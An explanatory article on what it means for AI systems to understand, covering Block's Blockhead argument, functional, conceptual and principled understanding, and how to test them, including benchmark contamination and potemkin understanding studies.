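# Functional, conceptual and principled understanding in AI systems, and how to judge each

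## What it means to say that a machine understands

The question of machine understanding is what, if anything, an artificial intelligence (AI) system grasps about the things it deals with, such as the language it produces, the objects in the photographs it labels, or the sums it gets right. Philosophers debated this question decades before large language models (LLMs) made it a practical one. LLMs, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text and can hold a conversation on almost any subject. Opinion about them is polarised. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) lists slogans ranging from "stochastic parrots" and "glorified autocomplete" to "superhuman reasoners", and argues that both camps mistake one real feature of the systems for a complete description of them.

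Disagreements about whether a machine understands are partly about the machine and partly about what "understands" means. Someone who claims that a model understands addition may mean that it gets sums right, including sums that weren't in its training data. They may mean that it has some concept of number, which it applies to "7", "seven" and seven dots alike. Or they may mean that it has learned how addition works rather than memorising the answers. A model could meet one of these standards and fail another, so two people can agree on everything the model does and still disagree about whether it understands addition.

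### Understanding as a grasp of connections

Philosophers agree on little about understanding, but many start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how it fits together. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) bases its account of AI systems on this idea and cites precedents for it. Ludwig Wittgenstein described understanding as "seeing connections". For Jonathan Kvanvig, it means grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information, and for Stephen Grimm, it is an ability to see how the parts of a thing relate.

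This kind of understanding differs from knowing many facts. Someone who has memorised a month of high-water times at one harbour knows nearly sixty facts, but they are little help once the month ends. Someone who knows that the tides follow the Moon may not know a single time by heart, but can work out why high water comes later each day, roughly how the tides will run next month, and what would happen if the Moon were further away. The memoriser's facts are unconnected, so removing one leaves the rest unchanged, and nothing else follows from adding one. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) makes the same distinction between seeing why things are as they are and seeing only that they are so.

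Because understanding depends on these connections, "what if" questions are a natural way to look for it. The philosopher James Woodward goes further, according to *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review that joins philosophy, psychology and computer science. In his view, "seeing" or "grasping" a connection ultimately means being able to say what would have happened if things had been different.

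Understanding also comes in degrees, since one can grasp more or fewer connections. Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, adds that people grade it against a comparison class. A child may understand something well for a four-year-old, and a grasp of calculus that is good for a school pupil would be poor for a professor. So a yes or no answer to "does it understand?" usually leaves out the degree of understanding and the comparison class, for people as much as for machines.

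The idea leaves the meaning of "grasp" unsettled. It could mean having an inner model in which the parts are connected, or being able to do certain things, such as answer Woodward's questions. The model and the ability mostly go together in people, but they need not in machines, and a thought experiment from 1981 describes a case in which one exists without the other.

### Why good answers leave the question open

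In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argues against views of intelligence based on the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He first gives the best version of such a view, which holds that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make. He then describes a machine that meets this standard but that he considers plainly stupid.

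To build the machine, a large, clever and well-funded team starts with every string of sentences that a typist could type in an hour. The number of strings is gigantic but finite. The team keeps those that read as conversations in which one party always talks sense, and records them on tape. To keep the replies in character, the team might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that start with A, chooses one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The interrogator answers with C, and the machine finds the strings that start with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is up.

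Block's machine gives a sensible reply to whatever anyone types. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of all its clever remarks beforehand. Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead. A closely related case is John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages from a rule book. Block's argument also applies to understanding, with little change. On the connections view, Blockhead doesn't understand tides because, although its tape may hold a billion conversations about them, nothing in the machine connects those conversations to each other or to the Moon.

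Block considers the objection that nobody could build his machine. He takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences for an hour of conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and that a counterexample to such a claim only needs to be possible.

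That seems right, but the arithmetic also helps in judging real machines. If no physical memory could hold the table, then a real program that talks sense for an hour on any subject is not using one, and its good answers are evidence of a more compact method, though not yet of a very sophisticated one. Block imagined a hybrid that combined a modest stock of stored conversations with verbal tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. Weizenbaum's program, about two hundred lines long, fooled people in short exchanges by picking up on words such as "father" and "everybody".

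Ben-Yami gives a different reply in *Behaviorism and psychologism*. He accepts that the machine has no intelligence, but argues that the reason is its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If he is right, a good enough observer never has to examine the machine's insides. The dispute matters less in practice, because nobody tests a system on every remark it could meet, and any finite set of good answers could come from a lookup table, a rule, or many things in between.

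Block allowed that a machine could be intelligent without working the way people do. He imagines Martians who behave just as humans do but have quite different mental machinery, and he counts them as intelligent. His argument rules out one kind of inner process without specifying the right kind, and Block admitted that he could say little about the "richness" of processing that his machine lacks. Later accounts of machine understanding mostly try to fill that gap.

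Current language models are not literally Blockheads. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that they memorise some passages word for word, but also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and that their capacity to memorise is limited. A sceptic can more plausibly argue that the models interpolate between examples they have seen and fail on cases beyond those examples. Beckmann and Queloz describe a related deflationary picture, in which a model does little more than tally which words tend to follow which, so that it continues "The best pet is a" with whichever animal most often came next. They suggest that people stop trying to classify language models as a group. One model can contain memorised passages, word statistics, rough shortcuts and more sophisticated mechanisms, so we need to find out which of these it uses for a given task.

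### The forms of understanding and where their names come from

We attribute functional understanding to a system because it reliably does what understanding enables, such as handling new cases and answering "what if" questions. The definition doesn't depend on how the system works, so Blockhead has functional understanding of an hour's typed conversation. Some readers will take this as a reason not to call mere performance "understanding". But reliable performance over a wide range is often what people want from a machine, and it deserves a name as long as nobody takes the name to imply anything more.

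Conceptual understanding means having and using one internal representation that unites the many ways a thing or property can appear. A model with a concept of Michael Jordan would connect his name, his nickname, a photograph of him and the phrase "the Chicago Bulls' number 23" to the same man. In neural networks, the candidates for such representations are called features.

Factual understanding, which Beckmann and Queloz call "state-of-the-world understanding", lies between conceptual and principled understanding. A system has it if it represents the state of the world and updates that representation as the world changes. In their example, a model could produce the sentence "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" because those words often occur together, or because it links its concept of Jordan to its concept of a basketball player, but only the link would count as factual understanding.

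Principled understanding means having a compact procedure that captures the rule behind many facts, rather than a store of memorised cases. In addition modulo 113, for example, the count returns to 0 on reaching 113, so 100 + 20 = 7. A system can store the answers to all 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, or it can carry out the addition. To find out which it does, researchers look for a circuit, a connected set of parts in the network that performs one identifiable computation.

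The conceptual, factual and principled forms of understanding come from Beckmann and Queloz, who arrange them in tiers. The lowest tier consists of concepts, the next of facts that connect concepts, and the highest of principles that unify facts. Their focus is mechanistic interpretability, the research that works out which internal computations produce a network's outputs, so they tie each tier to something a researcher might find inside a model.

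Functional understanding comes from accounts that identify understanding with an ability. Chen and colleagues trace these accounts to Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning lies in its use, to behaviourism in psychology, and to the Turing Test. Stokhof develops a version for AI. On his reading of Wittgenstein, to say that someone has understood is to say that they can do something in the right way. Inner states will accompany this ability, but understanding does not consist in any particular one of them.

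Functional understanding is more demanding than it sounds. Stokhof's watch reminds him every hour to stand up, even when he is ill. He concludes that it does not understand, because it cannot detect that the situation has changed or find a better response. Lin uses the phrase "functional understanding" itself, for roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and contrasts it with the embodied, experiential understanding that people have.

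The threefold scheme of functional, conceptual and principled understanding combines two lines of work. Conceptual and principled understanding, like the factual form between them, concern what a system has inside, while functional understanding concerns what it produces. Functional understanding is not the lowest level on the same scale, because a system might perform well with few or no concepts or rules, or might have a concept that some other defect keeps it from using.

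Other schemes divide understanding differently. *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* (Defays, 2026) distinguishes referential, inferential, pragmatic and experiential understanding. It also reports a scheme by the philosopher David Chalmers that separates being able to explain a thing, being able to use it, and having the conscious experience of understanding it. Chalmers's use-based kind is close to functional understanding. His explanatory kind overlaps with principled understanding, though a system could follow a rule without being able to explain it. The main advantage of the functional, conceptual and principled scheme is that each form goes with a kind of evidence that researchers know how to collect.

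People who write about minds use the word "functional" in at least three ways. In "functional understanding", as defined above, it refers to what a system can do. In the philosophy of mind, functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning its causes and effects. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the focus on observable competence behaviourist and the focus on the organisation and causal role of inner states functionalist. When Beckmann and Queloz say that a representation inside a model is functionally analogous to a human concept, they mean that the two have similar causal roles, and evidence for the claim bears on conceptual understanding.

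Psychologists who study explanation use the term "functional understanding" in yet another way. For Tania Lombrozo and Daniel Wilkenfeld, it means knowing what a thing is for, rather than how it works. Many people know that a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature but have no idea how it does so. A language model may well have this kind of knowledge about thermostats, but this only identifies what the model understands, namely the thermostat's purpose, and leaves open what form that understanding takes.

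### Naming the system, the target and the claim

Anyone who wants to judge a claim of understanding has some work to do before looking at test results. Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and give a procedure in five steps:

1. Name the system, at a definite level: base, trained, embedded or distributed.
2. Name the target, the thing the system is supposed to understand.
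3. State the notion of understanding behind the claim: something inside the system, something it can do, or both, and whether a certain causal history or conscious experience is also necessary.
4. Compare the claim with the evidence. If the evidence is of the wrong kind, or does not reach as far as the claim, narrow the system or the target until the two match.
5. Only then say whether the system understands the target.

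For the forms defined above, the third step amounts to saying whether the claim is functional, conceptual, factual or principled.

The levels in the first step are easy to confuse. A base system is a type of technique, such as transformer-based language models in general. A trained system is one finished product with its settings frozen, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. An embedded system is a trained system that can draw on something else while it runs, such as a search engine, a database, or a person who supplies hints. A distributed system is a whole group, such as a model and its user, and the understanding need not reside in any single member. The claim "LLMs don't understand language" is about a base system, but the evidence for it nearly always comes from a few trained systems.

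Results that Lin collects show that the choice of level can change the answer considerably. GeneGPT, a language model with access to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. In a 2024 trial, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. A follow-up used the same cases but had the doctor and the model assess each case separately before the model wrote a synthesis. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82 and 85%, against 75% with conventional resources. In a question about whether "the AI" understood those cases, "the AI" could mean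 at least three things: GPT-4 alone, a doctor consulting GPT-4, or the workflow that combines their separate assessments.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) holds that the thing that understands is often the deployed pipeline: the trained network plus the fixed routines that turn the world into inputs and turn outputs into claims about the world. It sensibly requires these routines to be stably coupled to the network, so that the whole forms one reliable competence. If a user does the interpreting anew each time, part of the credit belongs to the user. Chen and colleagues note a further complication with commercial products, which is that what looks like one model may route different questions to different models, and an outside researcher may have no way to tell.

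A claim that a system understands something should be just as precise about the target, meaning what the system is said to understand. "Language" could mean the meanings of words, the syntax of English or the unstated point of a remark, and a system can be good at one of these and poor at the others. The target also affects which notion of understanding is appropriate, since understanding a programming language may be different in kind from understanding a person.

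The fourth step depends on whether passing a test is what understanding consists in, which makes the result constitutive, or only a sign of understanding, which makes it evidential. A high score on the bar exam lets law graduates practise, but Chen and colleagues suggest that few people think the score is itself legal understanding. People treat it as a sign because, in human candidates, a high score tends to go with knowledge of the law, an ability to apply it to new cases and some relevant experience. GPT-4 can score in the top 10%, by the figure Chen and colleagues cite, but nobody has shown that its score goes with the same things. The same result may therefore be weaker evidence of understanding for the model than for a graduate, or no evidence at all.

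Even if understanding is only an ability, a single test score hardly ever constitutes it. The ability covers cases that no examiner will set, so any actual test samples the ability and gives only evidence about it. The gap between score and understanding is wider for conceptual and principled understanding, because the score then has to support a conclusion about how the system works internally.

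### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues illustrate all this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP contains a finite table of observations: the distance fallen in one second, in two seconds, and so on. EQUATION computes

d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth. For two seconds it gives 19.6 metres and for three seconds 44.1. On the same test, LOOK-UP is correct for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula leaves out the air. Real objects meet resistance as they fall, and the measurements in the table already include it.

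Two scientists accept these figures. Dr Benchmark thinks that test performance at least partly constitutes understanding, and concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Decode thinks that performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and prefers EQUATION because its internal structure captures something about how the data were produced that the table leaves implicit at best. More testing of the same kind would not settle their disagreement, because they differ over what the 83% and the 76% are evidence of.

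If understanding depends on what a system has inside, EQUATION has a better claim to it than LOOK-UP, even on inputs where the two programs give identical answers. EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, with distance quadrupling when time doubles, whereas LOOK-UP contains only entries from which a person could discover that relationship.

If understanding is an ability, whether a system understands depends on which ability we mean. LOOK-UP scores higher on this one test. But few people who hold an ability account would judge by that score alone, because the ability they care about includes handling new cases. If the systems are asked for the distance after 2.5 seconds, which is not in the table, LOOK-UP has nothing to return, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. Dr Benchmark can therefore switch to favouring EQUATION and still hold that performance is what counts.

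It also matters how much the new case differs from the old ones. Suppose a programmer lets LOOK-UP average the neighbouring entries when one is missing. It would now answer 31.9 metres for 2.5 seconds, which, ignoring air resistance, is close enough to pass many tests, but it would still be a table. A time well beyond the last entry would reveal this, and so would a question about the Moon, where g is about 1.6. To give 3.2 metres for two seconds there, EQUATION needs one number changed, while LOOK-UP needs every entry replaced. EQUATION has this ability by itself only if it accepts g as an input. If g is fixed in the program and a person has to change it, the system that answers the question about the Moon is the program together with that person.

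If understanding requires the right causal history, LOOK-UP may have an advantage because its entries come from actual measurements, but this would support at most a narrow claim about those falls in those conditions. If understanding requires conscious experience, the example gives no basis for choosing between the programs.

EQUATION has a compact rule where LOOK-UP has stored cases, which is the contrast that defines principled understanding. Functional understanding depends on the range of cases in question. Neither program has much of a claim to conceptual understanding, because neither has any means of recognising a falling stone as a falling object under another description. EQUATION therefore fits awkwardly into a strict hierarchy, as it seems to have a rule without the concepts that are supposed to come first. One might reply that a bare formula is too little to count as principled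 understanding of anything. Either way, this is a reason to check each form separately rather than infer the lower tiers from the higher.

The 76% also needs a second look, because EQUATION's formula is false of every object that falls through air. Philosophers disagree about whether a false formula can amount to understanding. Some hold that idealisations such as the frictionless plane help people understand real systems although they are not strictly true. Others reply that when an idealisation helps, the help comes from its accurate parts. Both sides can credit EQUATION with some understanding, and the fourth of the five steps gives a way to say how much. The evidence supports understanding of how objects fall in a vacuum, and perhaps of how compact, heavy ones fall over short distances in air. It does not support understanding of how objects fall in general, including light ones such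 as feathers.

### How a neural network works

Nearly all the systems in dispute are neural networks, and most of the evidence about concepts, facts and rules refers to their parts. A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Large models have billions of these weights. If a neuron has inputs of 0.5 and 2 and weights of 1.2 and −0.4, the sum is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. A common function turns every negative sum into 0, so with that function the neuron outputs 0.

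Training sets the weights, and they stay the same in ordinary use. The numbers that the neurons produce, called activations, change from one input to the next. A layer's activations for a given input can be treated as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A layer of a thousand neurons then maps every input to a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and researchers can study which inputs end up near each other and which directions in the space correspond to something recognisable.

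A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a vector and passes the vectors through its layers. Almost all current language models use a design called the transformer, whose layers contain a step called attention. Attention updates the vector for each token with information from other tokens in the text, in proportion to how relevant they are. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner, it allows the vector for "it" to take up information from "class". After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one, given all the tokens so far:

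P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

To write text, it selects a likely token, adds it to the end and runs again on the longer sequence.

Training reduces the model's prediction error. The model receives a passage of real text and, at each point, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. A loss function then calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If the text is "To be or not to be" and the model gave the final "be" a probability of 0.9, the loss for that token is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. If the model gave it a probability of only 0.01, the loss would be about 4.6. An algorithm works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Developers repeat this over collections of text that often contain trillions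 of words.

The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. To make a chatbot, developers train it further on example conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. This further training changes the same weights, and Lin warns against picturing it as a removable filter on top of an unchanged core.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and so cannot understand. People who make this inference overlook later training and mistake the objective that shaped the weights for a full description of what the weights now do. A network trained on all 12,769 sums modulo 113 can reach a low loss either by storing the answers or by finding a way to add. The loss does not distinguish the two cases, so researchers have to hold some sums out of training and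 test the network on those, or examine its weights and activations.

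## Judging functional understanding from what a system does

A teacher finds out whether a pupil understands something by setting problems, without looking inside the pupil's head. According to ability accounts of understanding, this tests understanding directly, because understanding is what the pupil can do rather than a hidden state behind it.

### Why an ability might be enough

Wittgenstein gives the classic argument in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). One person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another watches, and the watcher suddenly says that he can go on. He may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the gaps are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or simply felt that he knew the series. Wittgenstein denies that any of these events is the understanding. Someone could think of the formula without knowing how to use it, and we wouldn't say that person understood the series. We say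 the watcher understands because he has learned to work with such series and can continue this one with 41 and 55.

The same argument applies to other inner states that might be proposed as what understanding is. Suppose someone claims that understanding a subject is having a certain representation of it. If a system could have that representation and be unable to do anything with it, the representation is not enough for understanding. If no system could, the claim already includes what the representation lets the system do. It is therefore hard to leave ability out of an account of understanding, though an opponent can still hold that understanding also requires an inner state.

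The philosopher Alison Hills spelled out in 2016 which abilities go into understanding why something is so. Take the fact that ice floats on water because it is less dense than water. On her account, someone who understands why ice floats can, in suitable circumstances:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it floats;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. conclude that ice will float on water from the information that it is less dense;
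4. draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, for example that ice will sink in pure alcohol, which is less dense than ice;
5. give the right explanation when told that ice floats on water;
6. give the right explanation when told that it sinks in alcohol.

Someone who remembered textbooks well could show most of the abilities on this list. The fourth and sixth are the hardest to fake because they concern cases that differ from the one the person learned about. Hills was writing about people, and also required them to believe the explanation. Chen and colleagues note that whether current AI systems have beliefs at all is controversial, so a test for machines has to rely on the abilities alone.

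Woodward's "what if things had been different?" questions widen the fourth ability because they also cover changes that make no difference. If the ice cube were twice as large, it would still float. It would also float on the Moon, because weaker gravity reduces the weight of the ice and the water by the same proportion. A person who has memorised "bigger things are heavier, and heavy things sink" will get the large cube wrong, while someone who understands that floating depends on density knows which changes to ignore.

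### What to test for

These accounts suggest five criteria for functional understanding: reliability, generalisation, counterfactual answers, explanation, and agreement between explaining a concept and using it.

Reliability means getting case after case right, and average scores can hide unreliability. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tests models on puzzles in which they have to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to new ones. Each task has ten test queries that depend on the same rule. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, had an overall accuracy of 63.48%, and it solved at least one query on 93.21% of the tasks but all ten on only 23.17%.

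If Qwen3.5-27B either had the rule for a task or lacked it, and always applied the rules it had correctly, it would have solved all ten queries on about 63% of the tasks and none on the rest. If it had an independent 63.48% chance of solving each query, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of the tasks. The actual share lies between these two. The model seems to have a dependable grasp of some of the rules, and for many others it has something that works only part of the time.

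Generalisation is success on cases that were not in the training data, and answering counterfactual questions correctly is generalisation to cases that are not real. People find explanation the most natural criterion, but it is the weakest one for judging a language model, because the training text contains good explanations of almost everything. Explanation is more useful when combined with the last criterion. If a model explains that density decides what floats and then predicts that a large log will sink because it is heavy, it did not use the explanation to make the prediction.

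In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) proposed a benchmark for scientific subjects built on the same idea. They treat understanding as an ability to perform certain tasks, and sort the tasks into levels. At the lowest level, a person or machine retrieves information; at the next, it arranges information into an explanation; and at the highest, it infers how things would be if circumstances were different. The paper doesn't report results from the benchmark, but scoring each level separately would be more informative than a single score, because it would show when a system retrieves information well but answers "what if" questions badly.

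*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) offers two further conditions, each presented as sufficient. The first is that a machine has scientific understanding if it can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact calculation and use them in a new context. For floating, this might mean saying straight away that a loaded ship will sit lower in a river than in the sea. The second is that a machine has scientific understanding if it can transfer that understanding to a human expert. This condition is less convincing, because a physics textbook can leave a reader with an understanding of floating, and nobody thinks the textbook understands it. If we exclude the textbook on the grounds that it has no understanding of its own to transfer, we have to know whether a machine has any before we can apply the condition.

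### Running the test

Suppose a judge wants to know whether a language model understands floating. She first needs a more precise target than "floating", because a steel ship floats although steel is denser than water, and a needle can rest on water because of surface tension. She might settle on whether a solid object floats or sinks in a still liquid, leaving out hollow objects and surface tension. Before testing, she should also decide which version of the model to test, whether it may use tools, and what score would count as a pass. If she waits until she has the results, she will be tempted to choose a target that suits them.

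She then writes variants of existing questions that test the same rule with different details. Whichever density was greater stays greater, so the right answer doesn't change, but the block of wood becomes a toy boat carved from a single piece, grams become ounces, and the information comes in a different order. In some variants, likely shortcuts should lead to the wrong answer. For example, a heavy log floats and a light coin sinks, so a model that judges by weight will get both wrong.

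*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) describes a case in which variants of this kind changed the conclusion. BERT, a language model from 2018, came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the answer options helped to predict the correct answer. When they removed these clues, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of random guessing. Nobody had worried about the clues because people taking the original test had no reason to notice them. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), many open-source models fail even trivially altered versions of tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel.

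The judge can next pose counterfactual cases that change the liquid, the size of the object or the strength of gravity, mixing changes that reverse the answer with changes that don't. A model that has learned to reverse its answer whenever a question contains "what if" will fail the cases where the answer should stay the same.

She also has to check whether the questions leaked into the model's training data. She can search for them online, but a developer's training data may contain text that a search engine doesn't find. Writing new questions is safer. *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026) describes replicas of four benchmarks, each with 250 questions that did not exist when the models under test were trained. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was not one of those models, wrote the questions using 10 to 15 of the originals as a guide. However, new questions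 may be easier or harder than the old ones. On one of the mathematics replicas, Llama3.1-70B answered every question correctly, so that part of the experiment had nothing to measure.

The last step is to compare the model with suitable people. For questions about floating, physics determines which answers are right, so the human results mainly show how hard the questions are. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) points out that some subjects have no such standard. For humour or social appropriateness, the judge needs the spread of human answers, because people can reasonably disagree and a single "correct" label would hide that. In either case, the people should answer the same questions as the model, including the variants, and have the background the claim assumes.

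### An invented result

In this invented example, the judge gives a model 100 original questions about floating and 100 variants, all with the answer "floats" or "sinks". The model gets 92 of the originals and 71 of the variants right, a gap of 21 percentage points.

Some of that gap could be luck. For two separate sets of questions, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 100) ≈ 0.10

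or about 10 points. The true gap is therefore probably somewhere between 11 and 31 points. Its size is uncertain, but luck is a poor explanation for the whole of it.

If each variant is paired with an original, the judge can learn more by counting pairs. Suppose the model gets both right in 68 pairs, both wrong in 5, only the original right in 24, and only the variant right in 3. The totals are the same 92 and 71, but the judge can read the 24 pairs in which changing surface details turned a right answer into a wrong one. If most of them involve heavy objects that float, she has a good idea of what the model was relying on.

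Something other than the rule either raised the score on the originals or made the variants harder, and the gap alone isn't enough to tell which. The model may have seen the originals in training, or may use a shortcut that happens to fit them. The variants may be badly worded, or may need an extra step such as converting ounces. If people score 90 on the originals and 89 on the variants, extra difficulty is an unlikely explanation, but if they score 90 and 70, it could account for the model's gap. To check whether the model saw the originals in training, the judge can compare its scores on originals that were online before then with its scores on equally hard ones that were not.

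The gap also doesn't show that the model has no grasp of floating, since 71 right answers out of 100 is well above the 50 or so that guessing would give. Suppose the model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, getting half of those right. A score of 71 then means that it knew 42 answers, and a score of 92 that it knew 84. With this correction, the model's performance halves between the originals and the variants, which sounds much worse than a fall from 92 to 71. Both descriptions come from the same data, so a reader needs to know which one a researcher is using.

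Even if the scores had matched, the judge could not have concluded that the model understands floating, because a shortcut she hadn't thought of might still work on her variants. Matching scores would support that conclusion to the extent that the variants ruled out other likely explanations.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Real tests can both pass systems that lack functional understanding and fail systems that have it. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was for a while a standard measure of how well AI models write software. Each task comes from a bug reported in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*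 (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

OpenAI staff chose 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so any fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't mention. For example, one description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three. Anyone who took failure on these tasks as a lack of understanding would have blamed the models for faults in the tasks.

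The 59.4% applies to tasks that the auditors selected because a model struggled with them, so it doesn't measure how many of the other 362 are faulty. But the 82 faulty tasks they found (59.4% of 138) make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and failed all 82 faulty ones would score at most 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

Leaked answers, by contrast, pushed scores up. The tasks and their solutions are public, and developers train models on the websites that host them. To find out what models remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 produced the exact repair for a fault in Django, a popular framework for building websites. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word from another repair. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash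 reproduced details of the task's description and solution. These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many of their correct answers depended on having seen them.

The two kinds of error also interact. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a setting around that version. A model would probably have failed this task if it worked only from the description, but it could pass by remembering the real repair. A high score on such tasks is therefore a sign that a model has seen the answer, and a model that is better at programming but hasn't seen it may score lower.

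OpenAI recommended that developers use another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After auditing this benchmark too, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were again too strict. Others checked too little, so incomplete repairs could pass, and human reviewers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. A model can therefore pass tasks it hasn't solved, even if it has never seen the answers. Anyone judging understanding has to read at least a sample of both the passes and the failures, because the score doesn't show which results are wrong.

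### Explaining a concept and failing to use it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that can explain a concept can also use it. The title refers to the façades that, according to legend, Grigory Potemkin put up to make villages look prosperous. They argue that a handful of exam questions can show that a person understands a concept because, of the countless possible ways to misunderstand it, people fall into only a few, predictable ones. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

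They state this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant string, such as a poem or a definition, as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who correctly answers all the keystone questions in S must have understood the concept. But this guarantee covers only F_h, the set of interpretations a person might have. A model may interpret the concept in a way no person would, answer every question in S correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding.

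To look for it, they used the definition of a concept as its keystone. They asked seven models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. They then set three kinds of task on the concepts each model had defined correctly. The model had to classify examples as fitting the concept or not, generate an example under certain constraints, and edit a text or a game so that it did or did not fit. The overall "potemkin rates" were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

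The models got about 27.5% of the classifications wrong, which is reported as 0.55. Since guessing gives the right answer half the time, the researchers doubled the error rate, so that 1 stands for guessing and 0 for a perfect score. This correction is legitimate, and is the same one that turned 71 into 42 in the invented example, but the results are easy to misread. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers, and halves all three columns. But only the classification figures were doubled. GPT-4o's generation failure rate of 0.78 in game theory, for example, is seven failures out of nine, and half of that would be three and a half failures. The 40% failure rates for generation and editing should therefore not be halved.

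The post's other criticisms are better. Students memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues also did not give the tasks to a human comparison group. They argue from selected examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, which is plausible for those examples but doesn't show how often people would fail overall. The post's author guesses that people would fail less often than the models, but without data nobody can say how much less.

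The post also objects to the source of the psychological examples, which came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists labelled each Reddit post for biases, and the majority decided. The detailed results suggest that this matters. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 9% of the examples in game theory, where the definitions settle the answer, and about 41% of those in psychology, where the answer depends on the psychologists' judgment. Part of that difference may come from disagreement over what a Reddit post reveals about its writer. In game theory, however, the generation tasks were difficult. For example, a model might have to construct a game in which one player chooses an action with a specified probability at equilibrium (the point at which no player gains by switching strategy). Gemini 2.0 failed all nine of these generation tasks, and Qwen2-VL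 failed every one it attempted after defining the concept correctly. Both models may have understood the concepts but made mistakes in the algebra.

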